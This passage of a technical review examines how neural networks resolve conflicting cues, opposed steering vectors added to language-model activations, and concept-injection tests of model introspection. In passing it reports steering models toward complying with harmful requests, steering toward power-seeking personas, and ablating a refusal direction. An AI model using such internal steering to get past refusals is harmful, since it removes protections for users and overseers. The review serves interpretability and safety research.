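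In a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, an estimated 536 units were attributed to shape and 477 to texture. This raised the share of shape units among those attributed to either cue from 34% to 53%. The same kind of training changed behaviour much more, raising shape bias from 22% to 81% in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. The estimates for the first three stages hardly changed, so the training mostly affected the later stages.

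Islam and colleagues also trained a small network to recover object silhouettes from ResNet-50's final activations. It scored 79.8 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the true silhouettes, close to the 82.2 they obtained by training the whole network for the task. But on repainted images the silhouette score was 45.7, and the score on a similar test that required the correct category for every pixel was 8.5. A cue that is easy to recover from ordinary photographs may be much harder to recover when another cue conflicts with it.

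### Vision-language models

Vision-language models provide a better way to separate what a network represents from what it uses. Their vision encoder converts the image into vectors called visual tokens, which a language model combines with a written prompt. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested many such models on the original conflict images. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The encoder many of them shared had a shape bias of about 60%. They report that encoders represent both shape and texture, and that the language model tends to suppress one of them.

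Changing only the prompt could move shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The encoder received only the image, so the strength and location of both cues at its output were the same under every prompt. Later processing must therefore have changed which cue won. This is good evidence that the stronger cue at one layer does not always win, though the prompt could have changed the cues' strengths at later layers as well as the gain.

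*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to seven other conflicts in current models. Each image combines different objects, for example in its left and right halves, in its coarse and fine detail, or in a picture and the word written over it. Every pair of categories appears in both arrangements, so a preference for naming one category cancels out.

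Prompts were very effective for some of these conflicts. Gemma-4-12B followed the written word on 6.6% of images under a neutral prompt and on 98.7% when the prompt asked for it. It could also choose either the left or the right object every time when prompted. But asking for the fine detail raised its share only from 55.9% to 66.7%, and asking for the blue colour channel, only from 13.1% to 17.9%.

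Several of the cues that prompts could not reliably select were hard for probes to decode from the visual tokens, so the language model may have had little information about them to use. Location may also matter, since objects on the left and right mostly occupy different tokens, while coarse and fine detail overlap across the whole image. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained extra tokens and inserted them into the otherwise unchanged encoder. With these tokens, the models chose the requested cue 87–99% of the time in the foreground-background and coarse-fine conflicts, compared with at most 68% with prompts on the same models. Weak decodability therefore limits prompting, but a change inside the encoder can overcome this limit.

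### Why a decodable cue can lose

A probe may learn to read an activation differently from the way the network's later layers do. Its accuracy depends on the size of a cue's signal relative to the random variation around it. Suppose shape moves an activation by 0.5 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and texture moves it by 4 along another, with a standard deviation of 2. The shape signal is five standard deviations and the texture signal only two, so a probe reads shape more reliably. But if later layers have the same gain for both directions, texture contributes eight times as much to the output, so the output favors texture.

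A decodable cue can also have the stronger signal and still not determine the output, if the gain at its location is too low. AlexNet's probe results are consistent with either a weak shape signal or low gain, because they show that shape information was available but not how strong its signal was or how much the output depended on it.

Ordinary training does little to determine how a network resolves such conflicts. Cat shapes almost always come with cat fur, so a network can learn to weight either cue heavily and still classify photographs correctly. As with the toy model's rare combinations, which cue determines the label for a cat with elephant skin may be a side effect of learning from images in which the cues agree.

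Making the two cues equally strong in the picture would not solve the problem either, because the network's earlier layers determine how much each cue contributes to an activation. Let x be the amount of a cue in the image, e the activation strength that the earlier layers produce per unit of it, and g the gain from that activation to the output. In a simple linear model, texture wins when

g_T·e_T·x_T > g_S·e_S·x_S

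where T stands for texture and S for shape. Suppose the two cues are evenly matched only when the image contains six times as much shape as texture. The earlier layers might produce six times as much activation per unit of texture, with equal gains afterwards. Or they might treat the cues equally, with a gain six times as high for texture. The first explanation is about signal strength and the second is about gain, but both predict the same answers on every image. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the two signals inside the network or set their strengths directly.

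## Two opposed steering vectors added to one activation

A researcher can add a steering vector for each of two concepts to the same activation and record which concept the output expresses. Unlike a cue-conflict image, this method lets the researcher set the strength of each concept inside the network. In the experiments so far, one concept sometimes appears to win, but this may have more to do with the model's default behaviour, or with what the two vectors have in common, than with competition between the concepts.

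### Building the combined vector

The first step is to extract a vector for each concept. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) did this for 36 writing styles. A stronger model wrote instructions that elicit or suppress each style, as well as everyday questions, and the model they planned to steer answered the questions under those instructions. They computed each style's vector in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on answers with and without the style, here averaging over all answer tokens.

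If we make one vector by subtracting activations for pessimistic text from activations for optimistic text, and the other by doing the reverse, the two vectors are exact opposites and cancel when added at equal strength. Testing the concepts against each other therefore requires a common reference, such as neutral text. But then both vectors also contain whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples from neutral text, including things that have nothing to do with optimism or pessimism.

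The second step is to scale the vectors. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, *ORBIT* found that some trait vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at layer 7, and up to 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Many researchers therefore rescale every vector to length one and set their strengths with coefficients.

The last step is to add the vectors:

h ← h + α_A·u_A + α_B·u_B

If c is the cosine of the angle between the two unit vectors, the added vector has a projection of α_A + c·α_B onto A's direction and α_B + c·α_A onto B's. At layer 14, *ORBIT* reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. With both coefficients at 1, each concept has a projection of 0.55 in the first pair and 1.46 in the second. The two concepts within each pair are equally strong, but the signals in the second pair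 are more than two and a half times as large.

### A conflict that ended in collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, ran the simplest version of the experiment, which they call conflict injection. They took problems from three datasets meant to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B, they computed the average activation for each type. The difference between two averages, scaled to length one, gave a vector pointing from one type of reasoning toward another. They then added two vectors pointing toward different types at every token position:

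h ← h + α*(v₁ + v₂)

The strength α* is the largest of 15 tested values at which adding a single vector kept the output coherent, as measured by the average log-probability of the output's tokens.

They scored how closely each output matched the styles of reasoning, then compared the highest score with the scores of baseline outputs. They called the result a collapse if the highest score fell below the baseline's 10th percentile, dominance if it was above the 50th, and a hybrid if it was in between. As a control, they added ten pairs of random unit vectors at the same strength.

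Every trial ended in collapse, for both random and targeted pairs. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the effect came from the size of the addition, not its direction. This is reasonable, but the experiment was unlikely to produce any other result. Since α* was the largest safe strength for one vector, adding two vectors at right angles, each at α*, gives a sum 41% longer than that limit. Random vectors in 5,120 dimensions are almost always close to right angles. The targeted sum is also over the limit unless the angle between its vectors is at least 120 degrees.

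It is also doubtful that the vectors represented competing concepts. In a test on at most 15 problems, steering with a single targeted vector corrected 40% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random vectors, and five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one. The study's main finding is that the three groups of activations differ because the datasets have different formats, so the "deductive" vector may mostly represent how one dataset lays out its questions.

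The labels would have been hard to interpret even without the collapse. About half of the baseline outputs are above their own 50th percentile, so they would be labeled as dominance with nothing injected. Showing that one vector dominated the other would require checking that the output moved toward that vector's concept. Shrinking the sum back to length α* would have made the test more informative, preferably with two vectors that each work alone.

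### Interpolating between two film directors

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, used a gentler design in which one concept gradually replaces the other. They chose Steven Spielberg's films to represent optimism and redemption, and Martin Scorsese's to represent moral darkness. For each director they took 100 passages from screenplays, plot synopses and academic texts, averaged the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model, and subtracted the average for 100 neutral story passages. They scaled both vectors to length one and mixed them:

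v = λ[(1 − m)·v_Spielberg + m·v_Scorsese]

Here m is Scorsese's share of the mixture, which they set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and λ is the overall strength, which they varied from 0.5 to 2. For each combination of settings, they added the mixture at every layer from 20 to 38 and had the model write 50 short scenes about a moral choice.

The main measure was a classifier's estimated probability that a scene was in Spielberg's style. The table shows this probability for λ = 1 and the geometry that follows from the cosine of 0.29 between the two vectors at layer 28.

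| Scorsese's share (m) | Projection on Spielberg | Projection on Scorsese | Length of mixture | Probability of Spielberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | about 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.86 | about 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | about 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.86 | about 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0.49 |

By this measure, the output does not change gradually. Spielberg's style still dominates when Scorsese's coefficient is three times as large, and steering with the Scorsese vector alone brings the classifier only to a tie. With an equal mixture, the probability of Spielberg stays near 1.0 at all four strengths. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the Spielberg direction suppresses the Scorsese one.

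A simpler explanation is that the model writes like Spielberg even without steering. The paper suggests something similar, that the training data and later fine-tuning favour optimistic stories. But it reports no classifier score for unsteered scenes, so we can't tell how much of the "dominance" was there without either vector.

A default preference could even produce the whole pattern without any difference in gain. Let d be the model's default preference for Spielberg and g the effect of each vector. The net preference for Spielberg is then

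d + gλ(1 − 2m)

The tie at m = 1 and λ = 1 implies that d is about equal to g. At m = 0.75 the preference is therefore 0.5g, and Spielberg wins. At m = 0.5 the two vectors cancel and only the default is left, so Spielberg wins at every λ. Varying λ at an equal mixture, which Sahoo and Shenk did to rule out a weak Scorsese vector, therefore cannot rule one out. The classifier's score for pure Scorsese steering at λ = 1.5 or 2 would be more useful. If the default explanation is right, Scorsese should win there, as long as the text is still coherent.

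The other results don't show clear dominance either. A second classifier rated the scenes from −1 (morally dark) to 1 (morally optimistic). At λ = 1, the average rating was lowest, about −0.38, when Scorsese's share was a quarter, and it was about 0 for pure Scorsese. But the ratings varied so widely that this dip may be noise. For pure Spielberg, the range within one standard deviation of the average was −1.0 to 0.25. When Sahoo and Shenk steered only layer 28, the Spielberg vector shifted the rating by 0.47 and the Scorsese vector by −0.50. If anything, this suggests the two vectors had similar gains.

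They also report that the mixture is equally similar to both directors' vectors when m is about 0.4, and attribute this to Spielberg's greater influence. But if both vectors have length one, that point must be at exactly 0.5. For it to be at 0.4, the Scorsese vector would have to be 1.5 times as long as the Spielberg vector, which would favor Scorsese instead.

At λ = 2, scenes generated with mixtures at m = 0.25 or 0.5 were much more predictable to the unsteered model (perplexity 8–9) than scenes generated with the pure Spielberg or pure Scorsese vector (about 28 and 20). This result follows from the geometry because, as Sahoo and Shenk point out, mixing two unit vectors produces a shorter vector, with length 0.80 at the midpoint, which disturbs the model less. Any mixture and pure vector compared at the same λ therefore differ in length as well as direction. These mixtures also produced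 extremely long run-on sentences, so their low perplexity did not mean the writing was good.

### Steering toward several traits at once

Researchers who want a model to show several traits at once face the same questions in practice. Most of these traits don't conflict in meaning, so when one dominates another, incompatible outputs are unlikely to be the cause.

Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The orthogonalised method removes the second vector's overlap with the first before adding them. The tuned mean averages the two vectors after multiplying each by the coefficient that worked best for it alone. The unit-norm method scales both vectors to length one, averages them, and multiplies the result by a single coefficient. The remaining method injects the vectors at different layers. A language model scored trait expression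 and coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the average loss of expression compared with steering toward one trait.

| Method | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
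| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and with four traits, most methods had little or no effect. Dilution explains some of this, since averaging two vectors halves each one and averaging four cuts each to a quarter. It cannot explain all of it, because injection at different layers keeps both vectors at full strength and still lost 19–27 points.

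One trait often dominated the other, more noticeably with the unit-norm methods. At layer 20, the average scores of the two traits differed by about 13 points in both models, compared with 3–5 points when the vectors were injected at different layers. Although the two vectors had the same length, one had a stronger effect on the output. Tuned coefficients partly compensate for such differences, and rescaling every vector to the same length removes that compensation.

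The evidence on whether to use one layer or several is mixed. Subbiah and colleagues found that injecting the vectors at separate layers gave less coherent text, and they suggest that injecting both at a single layer may let the model balance the two effects. But their separate-layer method also used larger doses than the unit-norm methods. And when both traits worked best at the same layer, the researchers moved one vector by only one layer, a small change of location.

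Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, compared injecting an average of several persona vectors with injecting each vector at its own layer. They measured how much the score for a persona rose per unit of steering strength. In Llama, using separate layers raised this slope for all four of the traits related to AI risk, for example from 0.026 to 0.216 for power-seeking. In Mistral 7B, the slope fell for three of the four. Averaging reduces each vector to a quarter of its length, so part of the improvement in Llama may come from stronger steering. They also developed a method that chooses a layer for each persona at every generated token. It had the steepest slope in 21 of 28 comparisons, but most of the gain came from how it steered the prompt. Choosing the layers dynamically made a statistically significant difference to the slope in only one of the combinations they tested.

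Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had clearer success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They steered four models toward a different language and toward complying with harmful requests, injecting each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. The language vector worked best in earlier layers and the compliance vector in middle ones. The models often showed both behaviours, for instance by answering a harmful request in German. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and combinations became less reliable as the cosine between the vectors rose. *PERSONA* (2026) also added nearly perpendicular vectors, for "inventive" and "nervous", and got both traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a moderate coefficient is enough to express two traits whose vectors are perpendicular.

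Adding two steering vectors to one activation does not always make one of them dominate. However, we can infer little about incompatible concepts from a lack of dominance between compatible traits. A model can write in German and comply with a request at the same time, but it can't give two conflicting answers at once.

### Testing a vector against its rival

All of these experiments assume that a vector named after a concept affects the output through that concept. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) developed what they call the competing-target test to check this assumption, and applied it to two ethical frameworks. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on whether the rule behind it is sound, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much welfare the act brings about.

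The researchers built the vectors from 64 moral dilemmas, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each dilemma, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32, once with a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons, and once with an instruction that defined one of the frameworks and asked the model to apply it. They used three methods to turn the differences between the two sets of activations into unit vectors. They then added each vector while the model answered new dilemmas.

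Another language model graded every response for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for using the framework's standard, for applying it to the situation, and for how well this supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1. If v_K is the Kantian vector and v_U the utilitarian one, the specificity of each vector is

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

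In words, each vector has to raise its own framework's score by more than the rival vector does. The final result is the average of the two specificities. Here is an invented example of why both steps are needed:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kantian vector | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Compared with no steering, the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.1 and the utilitarian vector raises the utilitarian score by 0.2. Both seem to work. But each vector raises both scores equally, and the utilitarian one is simply stronger. The Kantian specificity is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the utilitarian specificity is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Looking at the second alone, we might conclude that the utilitarian vector is specific to utilitarianism. The average is zero, which is the right answer. (The averaging is only approximate when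 one score is also more sensitive to generic changes than the other.)

A random vector is a weaker control than the rival vector because it doesn't contain a request to apply an ethical framework. If the Kantian vector has a larger effect than a random one, the difference could come from Kantianism or from the request. The rival vector contains the same request, so subtracting its effect removes most of the generic part of the Kantian vector's effect.

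A small study could miss a real difference between two vectors, so failing to find one does not show that they are interchangeable. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test. They set a margin of 1/12, which is half a point on the six-point rubric and the smallest gain they considered useful. They classed a vector recipe as below the margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval was under 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed.

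In all three models, all six combinations of recipe and positive strength were below the margin, with highest upper bounds of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Prompting the model to use a framework separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98, so the grader could tell the frameworks apart. In a dilemma about a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, the unsteered response scored 0.83 for both frameworks. A Kantian instruction changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00, while the Kantian and utilitarian vectors each left both at 0.83 and produced nearly the same text.

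At the higher strength, the two vectors gave word-for-word identical responses in 5%, 8% and 31% of cases, depending on the model, so these pairs need no grader. In Llama and OLMo, these responses almost always differed from the unsteered one, which means both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered response.

That last result could mean that the steering was too weak, since the higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length before rescaling. Xu and Sun repeated the test at the natural length and at twice that length. Some results were too uncertain to classify. Two pairs reached the margin, both in OLMo, but in those pairs the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it further. The test can be passed, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone reached the margin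 in every model at twice their natural length, with specificities between 0.22 and 0.28.

The geometry helps to explain the difference. The cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the tones. We can split the framework vectors into a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

At these cosines, d makes up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part points in a similar direction to the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It also has a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared part of the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective, so it may represent a request to adopt some framework more than anything about ethics.

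A researcher who tested only the Kantian vector might see more moral reasoning and conclude that the Kantian concept caused it. If the utilitarian vector has the same effect, the cause must be something the two vectors share. The usual checks don't catch this problem. On the dilemmas that Xu and Sun used for development, three vector configurations passed a check that required a useful gain over both unsteered responses and random vectors, but their specificity was close to zero, and the gains disappeared on new dilemmas.

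The same split shows what happens in a contest between the two vectors. Mixing them with a share m for utilitarianism gives

(1 − m)v_K + m·v_U = s + (1 − 2m)d

Changing m only changes the small specific part, and an equal mixture is exactly s. Xu and Sun injected s alone in a different test, and responses moved toward the Kantian framework in all three models. The shift was a seventh to a third as large as the effect of prompting. In a mixing experiment, this would look like Kantianism having more influence than utilitarianism at equal strength. But a random vector of the same length also moved responses in the Kantian direction, by about a tenth of the effect of prompting, and s was clearly stronger than the random vector in only one model. Much of the apparent Kantian advantage would therefore come from how these models respond to almost any disturbance.

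The equal mixture of Spielberg and Scorsese also has no component along the axis that separates the two directors, so a preference for one of them has to come from the model's default or from how the model responds to the rest of the mixture.

Xu and Sun's main experiment used only eight test dilemmas, though the key result held up on 24 more. A second grading model classified every tested vector as the first did, but the two agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores. A different method might find a vector that separates the frameworks better. Steering along d alone, at several times its natural length, recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting without seriously harming the text. The models therefore have some usable signal for the choice between frameworks, but the ordinary vectors contain very little of it.

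### Equal lengths and different places

Mixing two vectors of equal length is a fair test of the hypothesis that the longer addition wins. When one of two equally long vectors consistently has more effect, as in Subbiah and colleagues' experiments, something other than length must matter. Equal lengths don't make the total signals equal, though, because the activation may already contain more of one concept. They don't make the gains equal either. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves that two changes to an activation can have the same length and extend equally far along a reference direction but still move a linear readout by different amounts, because the readout may also depend on the parts of the changes outside that direction. The proof does not show how often this happens in a real model.

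We learn much less about location from these experiments. Conflict injection and *Creative Collision* add both vectors at the same layers and tokens, so differences in layer or token position can't explain the outcome. The vectors do differ in direction, but each direction is tied to its own concept, so calling a direction privileged because its concept won only restates the result.

To test the effect of location, a researcher has to choose two locations using a separate measurement before adding the opposed vectors. Suppose single-vector tests show that tone steering has a high gain at layer 12 and a low gain at layer 24. The researcher could then run the crossed design with optimism at layer 12 and pessimism at layer 24, and again with the layers swapped. The unsteered model and each vector alone would provide the baselines that *Creative Collision* lacks. Kang and colleagues come closest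 to this design because they chose the layers from single-vector tests, but their attributes were compatible and they did not swap the layers.

Xu and Sun provide some evidence about location from a different kind of intervention. They replaced the activation at the last prompt token, at every layer, with the one the model has when the prompt asks for a framework. This reproduced the model's probabilities for the next word, but over the full response it recovered no more than a tenth of the effect of prompting. When the instruction is actually in the prompt, every new token can attend to the instruction's tokens, which are absent when only the activation is replaced. Xu and Sun had decided before the experiment that such a small effect would mean the intervention was limited by the token positions it covered, not the layers. That seems right, although they did not run the reverse test of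 keeping the instruction's tokens and replacing only the last token's activation.

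## Injecting one concept while asking the model about another

In the steering experiments, both concepts entered the activation as vectors. A researcher can also inject only one of them, put the other into the prompt, and ask the model to report on the injection. Whichever concept the model names had the stronger influence on its answer. Most of these experiments come from research on whether language models can report on their own internal states, where the competition between two concepts is usually a control.

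### What counts as a correct report

This section starts from Lindsey's experiment, described earlier, in which Claude models had to say whether they noticed an injected thought and what it was about. He injected a concept such as "bread" from just before the question until the end of the answer. A correct report requires both detection (claiming that there was an injection) and identification (naming the concept).

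The order of the two parts matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and used another language model to grade the answers. They told the grader to reject an answer that mentions bread before claiming to notice a thought about it. A model steered toward bread will probably mention bread eventually, and it could then infer the injection from its own words.

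Even a correctly ordered report doesn't prove that the model read the concept from its activations. It might sense something unusual without any information about the content, answer "yes", and then drift toward the word "bread" because the vector makes that word more likely. Asking about a second concept helps because sensing, reading and drifting predict different answers when the researcher injects concept A:

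| Process | Asked whether A is there | Asked whether B is there | Random vector instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a large addition | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading its content | yes | no | no concept to name |
| Drifting toward the topic | A's word becomes likelier | A's word becomes likelier | no particular topic |

### The mismatch test

Agastya Sridharan's blog post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a direct version of this test. The prompt mentioned a possible injected thought about, for example, "oceans" and asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether it detected one. Sridharan injected the "oceans" vector on matching trials and the vector for a very different concept, such as "masquerades", on mismatched trials.

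The test used 14 open models from five families, 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Each concept's five mismatched partners were the concepts whose vectors were least similar to its own. Running every combination once would take 1,750 matching and 8,750 mismatched trials per model.

Sridharan measured the YES logit minus the NO logit at the first token of the answer, and compared it with the value for the same question without an injection. If the models could read the injected concept, the difference should have risen more on matching trials than on mismatched ones. No model showed a statistically significant gap, and most estimates were close to zero. The post summarises this as models answering "yes" at indistinguishable rates, although the test compared logits, not sampled answers.

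This fits the idea that models detect an injection without identifying the concept, but Sridharan proposes a simpler explanation, that an injection mostly makes a model less certain. This can look like detection when the default answer is a firm NO. Injections also raised the YES logit on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", on average by about as much as on the question about injected thoughts, though individual models differed by up to four logits. With reversed questions such as "Is the Earth round?", injections pushed several models toward NO.

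Lindsey had checked for a general bias toward "yes" and found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. But counting answers can miss a change in logits. If the YES logit minus the NO logit starts at −10, a rise of 4 only increases the probability of YES over NO from about 0.005% to 0.25%. If it starts at −2, the same rise increases the probability from 12% to 88%.

However, the lack of a gap does not show that the two conditions are equal, which would require an equivalence test like Xu and Sun's. Each model's result also pools layers from 14% to 100% of its depth, which would dilute an effect confined to one layer.

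A researcher behind *Latent Introspection*, another concept-injection study, raised a different objection in the comments, which was that Sridharan left the steering on while the model answered. This adds noise and, according to the researcher, makes it impossible to tell whether the model identified the concept or drifted toward it. The *Latent Introspection* experiments steered only an earlier part of the conversation. According to Macar and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in that study reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

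### Models trained to follow the vector

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa got very different results from models they had trained to detect injections. They fine-tuned seven models with 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections. Afterwards it detected 91% and named the concept on 78% of trials, with no false positives when there was no injection. They then ran three controls on this model:

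| Control | Injected vector | Text | Correct response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | random, same length as a concept vector | ordinary question | deny an injection | 94% |
| Mismatch | concept A | claims that the injection is about B | name A | 89% |
| Text priming | concept A | gives B as the topic of discussion | report A | 70% |

The noise control used 50 random vectors. The mismatch control's 89% is higher than the model's usual 78%, so that control may have used easier concepts or stronger injections. Still, a model that only detected that something had been injected and took the concept from the question would have named B.

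Text priming had a larger effect, but the model never named B by mistake. When it failed, it apparently either missed the injection or didn't name a concept. The paper reports that detection under priming rose from 70% at strength 2 to 84% at strength 16, so a stronger vector partly overcame the effect of the text. Elsewhere, the paper calls the 70% figure identification instead of detection.

The trained models' detection also depended on a vector's direction, not just its length. Rivera and Africa extracted concept vectors with ten other methods and gave them all the same length. The model detected 64–96% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3.

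They explain why direction should matter with a simple statistical model. If Σ describes how activations normally vary at the injection site, the detectability of a vector v at strength α is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The formula gives the size of the addition relative to ordinary variation. If activations vary independently along two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 10, an addition of length 10 is five standard deviations along the first direction but only one along the second. The formula assumes that training has given the detector the direction to check.

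### Why trained and untrained models may differ

The most obvious explanation is that Rivera and Africa trained their models on these situations. A quarter of the detection examples were mismatches and an eighth contained random vectors, so the models had already seen this type of conflict, though not with the test concepts. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to follow the injected vector over the words in the prompt, but weak evidence that models do so without training.

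But training may not have to create the ability from scratch. In Gemma, it seems to have redirected an existing process toward the answer "yes". In the trained model, the effects of different concepts gradually rotated toward a shared "detection" direction over the later layers. The untrained model transformed the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the resulting direction did not trigger a report.

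Macar and colleagues also found that models not trained to detect injections can detect more than they report. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which had received only ordinary assistant training. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests increased the model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector, the same for every prompt, increased detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false positives. The rate at which the model both detected an injection and named the concept correctly also rose by about 55 points.

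An untrained model might therefore fail Sridharan's test because it doesn't report the content, even though the content is available. Running the mismatch test with this added vector would help to check this. If the model then answered "yes" much more often for matching concepts than for mismatched ones, the information must have been available without the vector.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

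Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that untrained models do detect injections but don't know what they contain. They injected 821 concepts in more than 61,000 trials with Qwen3-235B and 26,000 with Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over injection strengths, detection peaked at 54% of coherent answers in Qwen and 32% in Llama. Correct identification peaked at only 14% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

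Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", and the rest also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the model could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took about 43 words at one of the layers tested. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the steering needs time to pull the answer away from the default.

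Replacing the model's initial "Ok." with the injected concept's name increased Qwen's correct identification from 6% to 24% at one layer, whereas the largest increase in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. Without an injection, the model still reported detecting nothing when it saw the word. Words in the conversation can therefore influence which concept the model names without much affecting whether it detects one. Using a different concept's name in the same place would put the word in conflict with the injection. If detection carries no information about which concept was injected, a model injected with "bread" after saying "Oceans." should often report oceans.

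When steering stopped before the answer, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the injected concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and later, as drift predicts. For injections at layers 20 to 40, mentions did not fall significantly, so some information about the concept must have persisted from the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lasting effect of steering doesn't show that the model recognises the concept as an injected thought.

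Their results are harder to reconcile with Sridharan's explanation. In the middle layers, injections often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model then denied the injection. On ordinary questions with an obvious negative answer, injections lowered this ratio. But this difference did not hold for every other question. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, and in one of the better settings it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

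A "content-agnostic" detector may be more sensitive to some concepts than others, but it gives the same signal for all of them, as a smoke alarm does for different kinds of smoke. Macar and colleagues report detection rates from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees", and could predict 44% of the variation in these rates from the concepts' vectors. The high rates are also a problem for the idea that injections only create uncertainty, since a model completely uncertain between "yes" and "no" would answer "yes" only half the time.

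### Separate mechanisms for detection and identification

Macar and colleagues tested identification separately from detection by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while this forced identification improved as the injection moved toward later layers.

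They also identified "gate" features, components of the later layers that promote the answer "no" and become less active after an injection. When they restored these features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one produced detection claims in up to 25% of trials.

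This is good evidence that the two abilities use largely different mechanisms, though it doesn't settle how identification works. Since the steering stayed on, a model forced to name something could simply drift to the injected word. (A later section looks at whether one small part of a concept vector, its J-space component, drives these reports.)

Zou and colleagues found a similar separation in the task where a model has to say which of ten tokens received the injection. One group of attention heads, which move information between tokens, affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two other heads affected which position it reported. To make the two groups conflict, the researchers copied the first group's outputs from an injection at one token and the second group's outputs from an injection at another. The model usually reported the position that matched the second group's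 outputs.

Both signals came from the same kind of injection, so this experiment comes closer to testing location than one that compares text with a vector. With random vectors of the same length, the models scored below chance at finding the position, so length alone was not enough to produce a correct answer.

### Grading the strength of an injection

In the two-sentence comparison described earlier, Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could often identify the sentence with the stronger injection. It did better with strengths of 3 and 7 than with 3 and 5, which suggests that it had graded information about injection strength. The full experiment covered four pairs of strengths, ten concepts and 30 pairs of sentences at each layer, totaling 36,000 runs.

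The same model failed the simpler yes-or-no test. At layer 0 and strength 5, an injection raised the YES logit by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was "no". An overall shift toward "yes" can't explain the comparison result, because in that test the model had to choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2.

Hahami and colleagues did not ask the model to name the injected concept, because drift alone could produce the right word. Their study therefore does not show whether models grade strength better than they name content. Both sentences also received the same vector, so the stronger injection was both longer and further along the concept's direction. An experiment with two concepts, in which the longer vector sometimes pointed in a less detectable direction, would show whether the model grades length or something closer to length times gain.

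### When the rival is in the prompt or the picture

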